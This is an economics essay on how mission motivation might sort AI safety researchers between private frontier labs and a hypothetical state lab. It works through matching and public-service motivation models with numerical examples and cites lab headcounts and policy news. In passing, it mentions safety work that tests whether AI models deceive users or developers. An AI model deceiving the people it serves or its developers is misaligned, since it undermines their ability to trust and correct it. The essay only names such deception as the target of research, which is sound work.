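# Mission motivation and the sorting of AI safety researchers between public and private labs

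## The question and the people it concerns

Economists call it mission motivation when people choose an employer partly for what it is trying to do, and accept less pay to work there. It could affect a choice that AI researchers may one day face. Private companies run today's frontier labs, which train the most capable AI models. Suppose a researcher at one of them, who tests whether new models will deceive their users, is offered the same work at a government-owned lab. The job pays less and much of the work would be secret, but the lab has no shareholders waiting for the next release. The question is whether such researchers would accept, and which ones.

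### What safety researchers do and where they work

A safety researcher is a technical worker whose main task is to find, measure or reduce dangerous behaviour or misuse of AI systems. Some write tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Others attack models to expose their weaknesses (red-teaming), study their inner workings, or look for ways to train them to do what people intend (alignment). LawAI, a legal research institute, studied how the US government could call up experts in a crisis. It divides a somewhat wider pool, "AI security talent", into eight kinds of expertise, from foundational research and model evaluation to hardware and data forensics.

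AI safety researchers do many kinds of work for many kinds of employers. In late 2025, MATS Research, which trains people for the field, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders from labs, think tanks, non-profits, for-profit safety companies, and funding and government bodies.

The frontier labs employ the largest known group. LawAI puts the number at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the hundreds. Olson (2026) made a rough count in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column from March. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short digest of the column, Olson found about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. Around 200 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves roughly 170 at Anthropic and Google DeepMind together.

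That total is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. As Mentat points out, nobody has defined what it measures, and counts that include only full-time technical safety research are several times smaller. Reorganisations at the labs can also change who is counted. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice-president in July 2026, while its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. After a merger like that, someone can drop out of the count while doing the same job, or stay in it after moving to a different one. The labs are growing fast, too. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees on 30 September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), nearly half the March figure for all four companies.

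Governments employ fewer safety researchers. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and studies how to make them safer, reports over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its American counterpart began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The think tank IFP puts the centre's funding for the 2026 fiscal year at about $15 million and the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. The whole budget would therefore pay for about 43 people, with nothing left for computing. IFP estimates that the centre needs at least $84 million a year to do everything the administration has asked of it.

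No comparable recent figure exists for universities and non-profits. Most of their safety groups, including Redwood Research, a non-profit that LawAI singles out for its expertise, have between a handful and a few dozen members. These numbers are rough, but a government that wanted a frontier lab with a serious safety staff clearly could not fill it from its own ranks. It would have to hire from the private labs or from the small groups around them.

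### Four forms of state involvement

A state lab is a frontier lab that a government owns or directly controls. But governments can be involved in frontier AI in at least four ways, and hiring differs so much among them that the same researcher might accept an offer under one and refuse an offer under another.

In a civil-service agency, the researcher becomes a government employee, on government pay scales and under government rules. One example is CAISI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. According to NIST's job notice, an applicant for a research scientist post there must be a US citizen and must apply through the federal jobs website with a résumé of no more than two pages, since reviewers ignore a third. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also mentions guest-researcher arrangements alongside federal hiring.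 Civil-service agencies may be less rigid elsewhere. The British institute is also a directorate of a government department, but it advertises a special structure that lets it "operate like a startup".

A contractor-operated laboratory is one that the government owns or funds but a university or company runs. The best-known is Los Alamos, where the United States designed its first atomic bombs. The staff work for the contractor, so the government's security rules apply to them but the civil-service pay scale does not. LawAI finds pockets of AI expertise in the national laboratories, and more at MITRE and RAND, two non-profit organisations that run federally funded research centres.

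A consolidated project is a single government-run effort that replaces all private frontier development. A researcher who turns the project down has no rival frontier lab to go to. Economists call a labour market with one employer a monopsony, and that employer can set pay and terms.

Finally, a government can leave the companies in private hands and direct them closely, by deciding which models they may release, whom they may employ, or which military uses they must allow. This requires no recruitment, because researchers keep their jobs and shares while the purpose of their work changes. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* recounts one such dispute, in which the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to remove guardrails from its models. Had Anthropic given way, its safety staff would have been working towards somewhat different ends without changing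 jobs.

### Mission, outside options and sorting

An employer's mission is the set of features of its work that make some people value its success apart from money. A motivated agent is a worker who shares the employer's mission and gains personally from its success, even if the gain is only the satisfaction of having helped. How much the worker gains depends on the mission match, which is how closely the worker's aims agree with the employer's. Economists have formal models of such workers, but the main ideas can be explained without algebra.

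Suppose the private lab in the opening example pays the researcher $600,000 a year (an invented figure). Federal pay scales end at around $250,000, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*. If the researcher moves to a civil-service lab at that top rate, the difference of roughly $350,000 is a wage discount, the pay a worker gives up for a job he or she prefers for other reasons. The researcher compares the offer with the outside option, which is the value of the best job available elsewhere. That value includes salary, shares, colleagues, computing power and the chance to influence a model that millions of people will use.

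Private labs have missions too, so the discount may favour them rather than the government. A researcher who believes in a private lab's mission may already be working there for less than a competitor would pay. The discount can also be negative. Someone who objects to weapons work might want extra pay to join a lab with military aims, or might refuse to join at any salary.

Sorting means that different kinds of worker end up with different employers. It already happens between private labs. In May 2024, Lazzaro (2024) suggested in *Fortune* that distrust of OpenAI was helping Anthropic attract researchers, after former OpenAI board member Helen Toner said the company's chief executive had misled the board about safety. The two companies did similar work in the same city, so a difference in trust could plausibly decide which one a researcher joined. Lazzaro gave no count of who moved, so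 this example doesn't prove that sorting occurred.

An employer's character can affect both who takes the job (selection) and how hard people work once they have it (incentives), and the two effects are easy to confuse. Suppose that the staff of a state lab were unusually careful and hard-working. The lab might have drawn people who would have behaved the same way anywhere, or ordinary people might have become more careful because nobody there was pressing for an early release. If selection explains the result, the private labs are left with fewer careful people, whereas if incentives explain it, the total amount of careful work has gone up.

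Low pay further complicates selection. It deters people who care mostly about money, so a larger share of the applicants are committed to the mission. But people with no better offer also give up the least by accepting low pay. Both groups will sign for $250,000, and the employer cannot tell from the contract which group a hire belongs to.

### Why a state lab might attract them, and why it might not

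The hopeful hypothesis starts from ownership. A private firm has a residual claimant, usually its shareholders, who keep whatever is left after the firm has paid its costs. Suppose a safety researcher works unpaid weekends to make a model safer. Economists call this donated labour, meaning effort or forgone pay that a worker gives because they care about the result. In a private firm, the managers can respond by releasing the model a month sooner, and the owners collect the revenue. A state lab has no owner who profits from an earlier release, so a researcher there could expect the extra effort to make the model safer, and might accept lower pay for that reason.

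Some of the discontent that this argument requires does exist. In *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, researchers told Huo (2026) that the leading companies were too intent on racing to build more capable systems while safety fell behind. Even a lab with a public purpose in its charter is under pressure to race. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which the law obliges to weigh a stated public purpose against its stockholders' returns. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and describes a trust whose members have no financial stake and can elect a majority of the directors. Yet *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the filing, concludes that the company expects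 to lose to its rivals unless it automates AI research, and that it will slow down only if the whole industry does.

If Anthropic's legal structure protects its mission, a safety researcher there has less reason to leave for a government lab. If competition overrides that structure, the problem is having rivals as much as having owners, and states have rivals too. The mandate of the American institute, as described in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes ensuring US dominance of international standards and assessing how the country compares with its adversaries. A government lab has no shareholders to give it a motive for haste, but a government that fears falling behind another can give it one.

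The opposing hypothesis is that a state lab would repel the same people through its pay, rules, secrecy and military aims. LawAI describes many of these obstacles: months of waiting for a security clearance, conflict-of-interest rules that affect anyone who holds shares in an AI company, and hiring that takes three to six months even by the fast routes. Its study concerns short postings in a crisis, for which delays and forced share sales are especially awkward, so some of these obstacles would matter less to someone considering a permanent career.

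Secrecy may be worse than any of them. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), addressed to two White House officials in June 2026, cites reports that the American institute had been ordered to stop publishing the results of its tests on frontier models. The letter does not confirm the reports, but the prospect alone could matter to applicants. A low salary makes it more expensive to pursue a mission. For a researcher who would accept lower pay for the chance to warn the public, a publication ban takes away that chance, and a raise would not restore it.

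The two hypotheses can each be true of different people. A US citizen who blames investors for the race and does not object to defence work might welcome the offer. A foreign colleague who cares most about open publication might be both ineligible and uninterested. A state lab could therefore fill every post and still have a safety staff quite unlike the field it recruited from, so who accepts matters more than how many accept.

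### Evidence without an example

No government today owns or directly controls a lab that trains the most capable models, so the evidence on who would join one is indirect. Economic theory can identify the conditions that would make a state lab attractive, but not the size of each effect. Studies of teachers, health workers and civil servants measure how people trade pay against purpose, but few of the people studied had to give up shares in an AI company.

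Government AI institutes are a closer comparison to a public lab that builds AI. The British institute has hired from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so some researchers do move from private labs to government. But it tests and studies other organisations' models, and someone willing to examine a dangerous system for the public might refuse to help a government build one. Weapons laboratories did recruit physicists to build for the state in secret, but no private company was offering those physicists large sums to make the same weapon.

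Stan describes Heidecke's departure as the latest in a long series of safety exits and disbanded teams at OpenAI. Such departures show dissatisfaction with a particular employer, but they are much weaker evidence about the appeal of a government post. People who leave one private lab can join another, found a non-profit or return to a university, and none of those who left had the option of joining a state frontier lab.

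## A model of workers who care what their employer is for

Besley and Ghatak's economic model in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005) can show when a mission would make up for lower pay. They had schools, hospitals, charities and government departments in mind, not AI. But the model puts pay and mission into a single equation, so we can also use it to calculate how much extra pay a lab would need to offer a safety researcher who only partly believes in what the lab is doing.

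### One employer and one worker

An employer hires a worker for a project that either succeeds or fails. Suppose a state lab hires a researcher to test a new AI model, and the project succeeds if the researcher finds the model's dangerous behaviour before release.

The worker chooses how much effort, e, to put in, and e is also the probability of success, so an effort of 0.5 gives an even chance. Effort lowers the worker's payoff by e²/2. Because e is squared, each additional bit of effort lowers the payoff by more than the one before. Raising effort from 0 to 0.1 lowers the payoff by 0.005, while raising effort from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers it by 0.055, eleven times as much.

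The employer sees whether the project succeeded but not how hard the worker tried, so a contract cannot require a certain level of effort. It can include a fixed wage, w, paid whether or not the project succeeds, and a bonus, b, paid only if it does. Because the worker has no savings, the employer cannot charge a penalty for failure, and the fixed wage cannot fall below some minimum.

Success is worth π to the employer. For an ordinary company π is money, but for a state lab it can include whatever value the government places on safe AI. Success is also worth θ to the worker, apart from any pay. θ measures the mission match. It is high when the worker and the employer have the same mission, lower when their missions differ, and zero if either of them cares only about money. Because θ depends on both of them, the same researcher can have a θ of 0.3 at one lab and 0.1 at another.

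The worker expects to gain w + e(b + θ) − e²/2. A little more effort raises the expected reward at the rate b + θ and raises the cost at the rate e. The worker stops where the two are equal:

e = b + θ

In *Incentives and Organizational Design with Motivated Agents*, a lecture that restates the model, Ghatak (2026) compares θ to an additional incentive payment. A researcher with a θ of 0.3 and a bonus of 0.2 works exactly as hard as one who doesn't care about the mission and has a bonus of 0.5, but the employer doesn't have to pay for θ.

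### How large a bonus the employer offers

The employer keeps π − b from each success and so expects to make (π − b)(b + θ) − w. The worker gets the fixed wage even after a failure, so raising it does not increase effort, and the employer sets it at the minimum. The bonus is harder to choose because a larger one makes success more likely but leaves the employer with less from each success.

Much depends on the worker's outside option, u. If it is so poor that the worker would take almost any offer, the employer can choose whatever bonus suits it best. For an employer who values success more than the worker does, that is

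b = (π − θ)/2

If a state lab values success at 0.5, it offers a matched researcher, with a θ of 0.3, a bonus of 0.1, and the researcher's effort is 0.4. It offers a mismatched researcher, with a θ of 0.1, a bonus of 0.2, and that researcher's effort is 0.3. A larger bonus would make either of them work harder, but the lab uses larger bonuses where the match is poor. Besley and Ghatak therefore expect larger bonuses to go with lower effort across mission-oriented organisations whose workers have the same outside options.

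They cite studies finding that for-profit hospitals rely more on performance bonuses for managers than non-profit hospitals do, which fits the model. But non-profits may also use fewer bonuses because the quality of care is hard to measure, so the studies are not a clean test of the model.

When the worker values success more than the employer does, the formula gives a negative bonus, so the employer offers none. A lab that values success at 0.25 could hire the researcher with a θ of 0.3, pay only the minimum wage and still get an effort of 0.3, all of it donated labour.

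A worker with a good outside option can refuse such terms. At the effort the worker would choose, the job is worth w + (b + θ)²/2, and the employer has to raise the bonus until this equals u:

b = √(2(u − w)) − θ

The bonus now equals the amount set by the labour market, minus θ. This is the formula that matters most for a safety researcher with offers from several frontier labs.

Effort in the model is e = b + θ, but the employer lowers the bonus b by the full value of the researcher's motivation θ. Effort is therefore √(2(u − w)), which does not depend on θ, so matched and mismatched researchers work equally hard. In Ghatak's words, the bonus "simply taxes away the agent's motivation payoff". A good mission would then let a state lab hire safety researchers for less pay, but they would work no harder there than at a private lab that had to compete for them.

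### Why like pairs with like

Besley and Ghatak next let employers and workers choose their partners. Some employers want only profit, and the others have one of two missions. The workers divide in the same way. An arrangement is stable if no employer and worker who are not already paired could both gain by signing a contract with each other. In every stable arrangement, employers pair with workers of the same type.

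Suppose there are two public labs, one for civilian safety research and one for military work, and both value success at 0.5. Two researchers each have an outside option of 0.125, and each prefers a different lab's mission. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the fixed wage be zero. If the researchers are in the wrong labs, each needs a bonus of √0.25 − 0.1 = 0.4. Each lab succeeds half the time and keeps 0.1 from a success, so it expects to make 0.05. If the researchers swap labs, each needs a bonus of only 0.2, and each lab expects to make 0.15. A lab can offer part of that gain to the researcher it wants, so the original arrangement will not last.

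The general proof works by contradiction and does not assume that the researchers have equal outside options. Suppose each lab is content with a mismatched researcher. The civilian lab would get more from the researcher who prefers civilian work at the same price, so that researcher must be more expensive. By the same reasoning for the military lab, the researcher who prefers military work must be more expensive. These conclusions contradict each other, so at least one lab would want to switch. Similar arguments rule out a motivated worker staying with a profit-seeking firm while a mission-oriented employer has someone who cares only about money.

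Sorting therefore reduces the need for bonuses. But workers can sort only if they have different missions to choose from, which a consolidated project might not offer.

An employer without a matched worker can also move its mission towards the worker's. In an example from the paper, missions lie on a scale from 0 to 1, and each side loses half the square of the distance between the actual mission and the one it wants. For an AI lab, 0 could stand for publishing all its safety results and 1 for publishing none. Suppose the researcher wants 0 and the state wants 1. If the mission is set at 1, the researcher loses 0.5 and the state loses nothing. At the midpoint each loses 0.125, which halves the total loss to 0.25. The state does best at the midpoint, because a better-motivated researcher is worth more to it than the secrecy it gives up.

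This works only if the state can make a binding promise. If the state can set the publication policy after the researcher has joined, it will choose 1, and a researcher who expects that will ask for more pay or stay away. A government whose aims may change at the next election will have difficulty making such a promise.

### A state lab against a richer competitor

The outside option in the model comes from the private sector. When workers are scarce, profit-seeking firms bid against one another until they have no profit left. With a fixed wage of zero, each firm pays the worker the full value of a success as a bonus. If a success is worth 0.5 to a private firm, the worker makes an effort of 0.5 and gains 0.5²/2 = 0.125, which a state lab then has to match. When there are more workers than jobs, firms don't have to bid like this, and a mission-oriented employer can go back to the smaller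 bonus, (π − θ)/2. The market for experienced safety researchers is probably much closer to the case where workers are scarce.

More productive private firms therefore make hiring more expensive for everyone else. Besley and Ghatak see this effect in American non-profit hospitals. A study they cite found that these hospitals tied their top managers' pay more closely to economic performance as managed care spread and competition grew. They attribute the change to for-profit hospitals having become more profitable and able to make the managers better offers. They also suggest that British public services imitated private incentive schemes in the 1990s because unemployment had fallen and private wages had risen. Both explanations were made after the event, and others are possible. For example, a hospital under pressure to cut costs might reward managers for doing so even if nobody was trying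 to hire them away.

Suppose a state lab values success at 0.5 and can hire the same two researchers, a matched one with a θ of 0.3 and a mismatched one with a θ of 0.1. These numbers are invented and have no equivalent in dollars. If private firms also value success at 0.5, the outside option is 0.125. The matched researcher will join the state lab for a bonus of 0.2 and the mismatched one for 0.4. Both are worth hiring, but the lab gains three times as much from the matched researcher.

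If AI becomes more profitable, so that success is worth 0.7 to a private firm, the outside option rises to 0.7²/2 = 0.245, and both researchers need 0.2 more than before.

| Value of success to private firms | Researcher | Bonus the researcher needs | State lab's expected gain | Can the state hire with bonuses capped at 0.3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Matched | 0.2 | 0.15 | Yes |
| 0.5 | Mismatched | 0.4 | 0.05 | No |
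| 0.7 | Matched | 0.4 | 0.07 | No |
| 0.7 | Mismatched | 0.6 | −0.07 | No |

The mismatched researcher now needs a bonus of 0.6, which is more than a success is worth to the state, so the state would lose money by hiring this researcher even if no rule limited what it could pay. It could still gain from hiring the matched researcher.

A pay cap changes that. Suppose the state cannot pay bonuses above 0.3. While private firms value success at 0.5, the cap excludes only the mismatched researcher, and an official might defend it as a way to keep out people who don't believe in the mission. Once the private value reaches 0.7, the same cap excludes everyone. At a bonus of 0.3, the matched researcher would gain 0.18 from the state job, against 0.245 in the private sector. The researcher's θ is still 0.3, but that no longer makes up for the lower state bonus. Someone who saw only the unfilled posts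 might wrongly conclude that safety researchers had never cared about public service.

The cap has this effect only if the fixed wage cannot rise either. Otherwise the state could add a fixed wage of 0.065 to the bonus of 0.3 and make up the difference exactly. It would still expect to gain 0.055, compared with 0.07 without a cap. So a rule against large bonuses does limited harm if salaries are flexible. A civil-service agency whose salaries are also capped cannot do this, but a contractor-operated laboratory might be able to.

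### When the private lab has a mission too

The private firms in this model care only about money, and their workers get nothing from the mission. That is a poor description of a public benefit corporation like Anthropic. Besley and Ghatak point out that private firms often adopt missions, but they leave the subject for later work. The next step extends their model and does not appear in their paper.

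Suppose a private lab values success at 0.5, as in the first two rows of the table, but its mission is now worth 0.2 to the researcher. If the lab offers its full 0.5 as a bonus, the most it can afford, the researcher's effort is 0.7 and the job is worth 0.7²/2 = 0.245. A purely commercial lab would have to value success at 0.7 to offer as much. A mission that researchers believe in therefore helps a private lab compete with the state as much as an equal increase in the value of its product would.

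The matched researcher, whose θ at the state lab is 0.3, therefore needs a bonus of 0.4 to move. More generally, the state must offer the private lab's bonus of 0.5, plus the researcher's θ at the private lab, minus the researcher's θ at the state lab. The researcher would accept a bonus 0.3 below the private lab's to leave a purely commercial lab for the state, but only 0.1 below it to leave a lab with its own mission. If the researcher values the two missions equally, the state must match the private bonus in full.

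The value of the outside option also differs between workers. For a colleague who is just as committed to the state lab but regards the private lab's mission as public relations, the private job is worth only 0.125, and a bonus of 0.2 is enough. A state lab with a cap of 0.3 could hire this colleague but not the researcher who still trusts the company. In this extension, a badly paid state lab would therefore recruit mainly people who have lost faith in their present employer. A scandal at a private lab could help the state recruit more than a modest pay rise would, provided that the other private labs do not look more attractive.

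A company has a financial reason to cultivate a mission if the mission lets it pay less. In a model by Cabrales and Hauk, firms invest in purpose only insofar as it raises profits. Workers who suspect this may respond badly. The experiment in *What drives motivated agents: the 'right' mission or sharing it with the principal?* tried to separate the wish to work for a good cause from the wish to work for someone who shares it, and found that workers mostly cared whether the employer shared their mission. They may have reason to be careful, since employers who were not themselves motivated exploited their workers' motivation in the laboratory experiments of *Job Mission as a Substitute for Monetary Incentives*. A government would face the same suspicion if it praised safety in its recruitment but seemed to want the lab for another purpose.

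### An experiment with campaign letters

In ordinary workplaces, it is hard to tell whether a mission makes people work harder or attracts people who would work hard anyway. In *Motivating Agents*, Carpenter and Gong (2013) avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to missions, including ones they opposed.

The researchers built their experiment around the 2012 American presidential election. In September they asked students at Middlebury College to place their political views on a seven-point scale from strong Democrat to strong Republican. To measure how much the students cared, they also let them divide $100 between themselves and either Barack Obama's or Mitt Romney's campaign, and carried out the choices of five students picked at random. About two weeks later they began bringing students into the laboratory, 207 in all. Each student first spent 15 minutes addressing and stuffing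 letters for the college without pay, to show how fast they could work, and then 15 minutes doing the same for one of the two campaigns, with letters addressed to real independent voters in a contested Ohio county.

The experiment randomly assigned each student to a campaign, so about half worked for the candidate they opposed. Pay was also random. Some students received a flat $20, while others received $20 plus either 50 cents or a dollar for every finished letter.

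Matched students finished 15.63 campaign letters on average, 72% more than the 9.07 finished by mismatched students. Much of the gap arose because about a third of the mismatched students finished no letters, compared with one of the 104 matched students. Among students who finished at least one letter, the matched students still finished about 19% more.

Paying by the letter raised the mismatched students' average from 6.33 letters to 11.75, or 86%, but raised the matched students' average only from 14.65 to 16.57, or 13%. This supports the model's central idea, that an employer can use money to replace a missing mission. In this experiment money replaced only part of it, since the mismatched students paid by the letter still finished fewer letters than matched students on the flat rate.

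The equation e = b + θ implies that a given bonus adds the same amount of effort for everyone, but the extra pay added 5.42 letters for mismatched students and only 1.92 for matched ones. Carpenter and Gong use a more flexible version of the model, in which the satisfaction from working for a cause levels off as effort rises, and it predicts a difference of this kind. Another, simpler possibility is that the matched students were already working nearly as fast as they could, since the students averaged about 14 letters in the unpaid round for the college.

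The students who refused to work present a bigger difficulty. In the original model a mismatched worker still gets a little satisfaction from success, or at worst none. But someone who accepts $20 and then leaves the envelopes empty seems to dislike the thought of success, which would make θ negative. The comparison with students who had given nothing to either candidate, and so presumably cared less, points the same way. A match raised output by 27% relative to this group, and a mismatch lowered it by 43%. (The students put themselves in this group by how they divided the $100, so this comparison is weaker than the random one.)

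A negative θ would make a large difference to a state lab. If a researcher objects to the lab's purpose and has a θ of −0.1, the lab would have to pay a bonus of 0.6 to match an outside option of 0.125. The lab values success at only 0.5, so hiring this person would not be worthwhile even before AI became more profitable. For a lab with military aims, researchers who object may matter more than those who are indifferent.

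The experiment shows how a mission affects effort after people have been placed in a job. Its design cannot show which job they would have chosen, because none of the students could leave for a better-paid campaign. Addressing envelopes for a quarter of an hour is also very different from a career in safety research. The size of the effects therefore does not carry over to a frontier lab, though their direction might.

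### What the model leaves out

The model does not distinguish between public and private ownership. Besley and Ghatak (2003), in *Incentives, Choice, and Accountability in the Provision of Public Services*, explain that a government that made cars would have the same problems of organisation as General Motors or Ford. They focus on whether people care about the purpose of the work. In the example above, "state" is therefore only a label for an employer with a particular π and mission. If researchers would work harder for a lab without shareholders, as the hopeful hypothesis holds, the model has to represent this as a higher θ. It cannot show whether ownership has that effect.

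All workers in the model are also equally able. Employers can see what each worker cares about, so a state lab can offer 0.2 to the matched researcher and 0.4 to the mismatched one. If it could not tell them apart, it could still offer everyone 0.2, and only the matched researcher would accept. Low pay would be a good test of commitment as long as everyone had the same outside option.

Real researchers have different outside options, so low pay also attracts people with no better offer. A weaker candidate with a θ of 0.1, whose best alternative is worth only 0.045, will accept the same bonus of 0.2. This person's effort is 0.3, compared with 0.5 for the committed researcher, even before allowing for any difference in skill. Ghatak lists as one of the field's open questions how to select people when both ability and motivation are hidden.

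The result that like pairs with like may also fail when employers cannot see workers' motivation. *Market Incentives and the Evolution of Intrinsic Motivation* (Besley and Ghatak, 2016) presents a later model in which a firm needs two workers to produce anything and cannot see which applicants are motivated. In this model, competition does not bring motivated workers together in the same firms. Much safety research is teamwork, and a lab can learn only so much about a person's motives from an interview, so sorting between labs is likely to be much messier than in the original model.

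Success in safety research is also hard to recognise. If a new AI model passes every test, it may be safe or the tests may be poor. Ghatak's lecture includes a version of the model in which the employer sees only a signal of success, which is correct with probability q. Effort is then b(2q − 1) + θ. If the signal is right three times out of four, a bonus has half its usual effect on effort, and if it is right only half the time, the bonus has no effect. The worker's own concern for the result, θ, still has its full effect. Bonuses can also do harm when a job has several parts. A researcher who earns more for each completed test may spend less time asking whether the tests measure the right thing. Pay affects the quality of such work less than the basic model implies, though it still affects whether the researcher takes the job.

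In the original model, θ is fixed, so a bonus simply adds to it. Gerhards (2013), in *Incentives for Motivated Agents*, ran an online experiment with employees of a humanitarian non-profit, who chose higher effort when the mission matched their own, whatever the rate of pay. But high pay seemed to displace some of their motivation. Carpenter and Gong found no displacement among their students. The evidence is therefore mixed on whether raising pay at a state lab would weaken its researchers' commitment to the mission.

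Colleagues can also change θ. Ghatak describes recent work with Besley and Xu in which every recruit arrives selfish and some learn to care about the mission from the people already there. If the share of motivated workers at the start is above a certain threshold, the firm does better to keep investing in the mission, and motivation spreads through the workforce; otherwise it does better to give the mission up. If a state lab worked this way, it might have to pay its first safety researchers well above what their successors would accept.

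## Who volunteers for government work

The matching model treats a state lab like any other employer with a mission. Other economists have asked whether government ownership itself changes what workers will do for an employer, and who applies for a public job when it pays little and nobody can check how hard they work. These economists mostly had nurses, teachers and welfare officers in mind, so their theories need some adjustment to fit safety researchers.

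### An owner who steps in

*'Public service motivation' as an argument for government provision* (Francois, 2000) sets out conditions under which a government bureaucracy gets more effort motivated by concern for the result than a profit-maximising firm does. If a researcher at a private lab neglects a test that customers insist on, the owner will get someone else to run it to avoid losing money. A researcher who expects this has little reason to work hard out of concern for the result, because the test will happen anyway. A bureaucracy has no residual claimant, so nobody there profits from getting neglected work done. The work stays undone, which gives staff who care about it a reason to do it.

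Ghatak and Mueller (2010), in *Thanks for nothing?*, put the argument into a simple model with one worker and one manager. Working costs the worker 1 and makes the project succeed. If the worker shirks, the manager notices and can rescue the project at a cost of c, which might be the manager's own time or the wages of a closely supervised replacement. Success earns π in money, of which the manager keeps a share α, and it is also worth θₘ to the manager apart from money. The manager steps in if

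απ + θₘ > c

In a for-profit firm α is 1, and it is lower in a non-profit or a government body, where managers cannot keep the surplus. Suppose success earns 1.5, a rescue costs 1.2 and θₘ is 0.1. The for-profit manager steps in because the gain from a rescue is 1.6, which is more than it costs. A manager who keeps only a fifth of the money would gain 0.4, so they let the project fail.

This affects what the employer has to pay. The threat of losing the job deters shirking only if the job is worth keeping. When the manager will step in, losing the job must leave the worker at least 1 worse off, the full cost of the effort. When the manager won't, a shirker also loses the project's success. If the worker values that success at 0.3, losing the job need only leave the worker 0.7 worse off, so the employer can pay less.

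The theory depends on private owners wanting the neglected work done, and for some safety work they probably do. A company that sells a model to banks has a commercial reason to stop it from leaking customers' data. But if nobody looks for signs that a future model might deceive its developers, sales may not fall for years, and much of the harm could fall on people who aren't customers. For that kind of work π is small, and a private manager will leave the gap open just as a bureaucrat would. A researcher who does it at a private lab already has the motive Francois attributes to public employees. The state's advantage is therefore largest in the safety work that companies already want done.

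Researchers will donate labour only if the state is also willing to let projects fail. A government that thought its lab vital to national security would have a very high θₘ and would rescue any failing project, so its researchers would have no more reason to donate labour than those in a private firm. It would also be odd to want indifferent managers in a safety lab. Ghatak and Mueller find that a promise not to step in does more damage when even hard-working people sometimes fail. A careful tester can miss a dangerous behaviour, and managers with no reason to order a second test would leave it undiscovered.

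The hopeful hypothesis rests on a related argument, better suited to safety research, that private owners may turn their staff's extra effort into profit. Francois, in *Not-for-profit Provision of Public Services*, argues that non-profits avoid this problem because their managers do not answer to owners who want profit. A state lab could offer the same assurance, but so could a university or a group like Redwood Research. The state's assurance is also incomplete, since a finance ministry can see that the tests are getting done and cut the budget.

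Even where the mechanism works, most of the benefit may go to the employer, because workers do more of the work for less pay. Ghatak and Mueller show that non-profits can survive on these terms only if there are more motivated workers than jobs for them. When motivated workers are scarce, for-profit firms outbid the non-profits and drive them out. Experienced safety researchers are probably scarce now, so by this reasoning a state lab that relied on donated labour would lose them to private labs. The state lab's prospects would improve if an industry slump put many of these researchers out of work.

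### Would someone else do the job as well?

In the matching model, workers gain from a mission only if they serve it themselves. Francois and Vlassopoulos (2008), in *Pro-social Motivation and the Delivery of Social Services*, distinguish this action-oriented altruism from output-oriented altruism, which is concern for the result whoever brings it about. According to the replaceability argument, a researcher who simply wants AI to be safe achieves nothing by accepting a pay cut for a government job that someone equally careful and capable would otherwise take.

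Francois's *Making a Difference* shows that how strongly mission motivation draws people to a job depends on whether the employer can enforce good work. If a contract guarantees that whoever takes the job will do it properly, concern for the mission gives a person reason to apply only if the post might otherwise stay empty. The more potential applicants there are, the more people leave the job to someone else.

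If the employer cannot enforce good work, the replacement might be a shirker. Francois compares this with choosing the head of a university department. Most academics would rather do research and let a colleague take the post, but some will volunteer if the likely alternative is someone pursuing private aims.

The choice can be written as two inequalities. Let γ be how much a person values the work being done well, c the cost of doing it, w the pay, and σ the probability that it would be done well without this person. Someone who means to do the job properly gives up c − w and improves the result with probability 1 − σ, and so applies if

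γ(1 − σ) ≥ c − w

Someone who means to shirk collects w for nothing, but with probability σ takes the place of a person who would have done the work. That person applies if

γσ ≤ w

Suppose that c is 1, w is 0.4 and σ is 0.5. Francois derives σ from who applies, but this example fixes it for simplicity. People with a γ above 1.2 apply and work, and those below 0.8 apply and shirk. The people in between stay away. Some would do the job well but hope that someone else will, while others would shirk but care too much to take the place of a better candidate. If σ rises to 0.9, only people with a γ above 6 apply and work. If it falls to 0.2, everyone who would do the work properly applies. A committed researcher would therefore have more reason to apply to a state lab that seemed likely to fill its safety posts with careless people than to one that already had excellent candidates.

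Higher pay attracts more workers and more shirkers, and output can fall if it attracts more shirkers than workers. In one of Francois's numerical examples, a properly done job produces 1, a vacancy 0.5 and a shirker nothing. When each unit of output is worth 1 to the employer, a fixed wage at the legal minimum gives an expected output of 0.88. A contract that enforces effort perfectly, at the employer's best wage, gives only 0.84 because the post sometimes stays empty. When output is worth four times as much, the enforced contract becomes slightly more profitable than the fixed wage, and the employer compensates the worker for nearly all of the effort. So a government that valued safe AI very highly would have reason to check the work and pay for it properly rather than rely on sacrifice.

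The model assumes that every other job pays just enough to make up for the effort it requires, so taking a government post and idling in it is pure gain. This assumption fits the frontier labs badly. A researcher who now earns $600,000 at one of them would take a large pay cut to idle in a government post at $250,000, so shirkers are more likely to come from outside the frontier labs.

Francois also has no reason to consider what happens to the job a worker leaves, but a safety researcher does. Suppose the work matters equally in both places, and the chance that it would be done well without the researcher is 0.5 at the state lab and 0.9 at the private one. Moving adds 0.5γ at the state lab and loses 0.1γ at the private lab, a net gain of 0.4γ. If the two chances are equal, moving achieves nothing, however much the researcher cares. By this reasoning, a move achieves more when the researcher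 leaves a large private team for a new state lab with few safety staff. A departure from xAI's tiny safety staff would probably leave a bigger gap than one from OpenAI's. Some of a new lab's first recruits may also accept lower pay because nobody else is there to do the work, which would offset part of the extra pay that a lab without motivated colleagues might have to offer.
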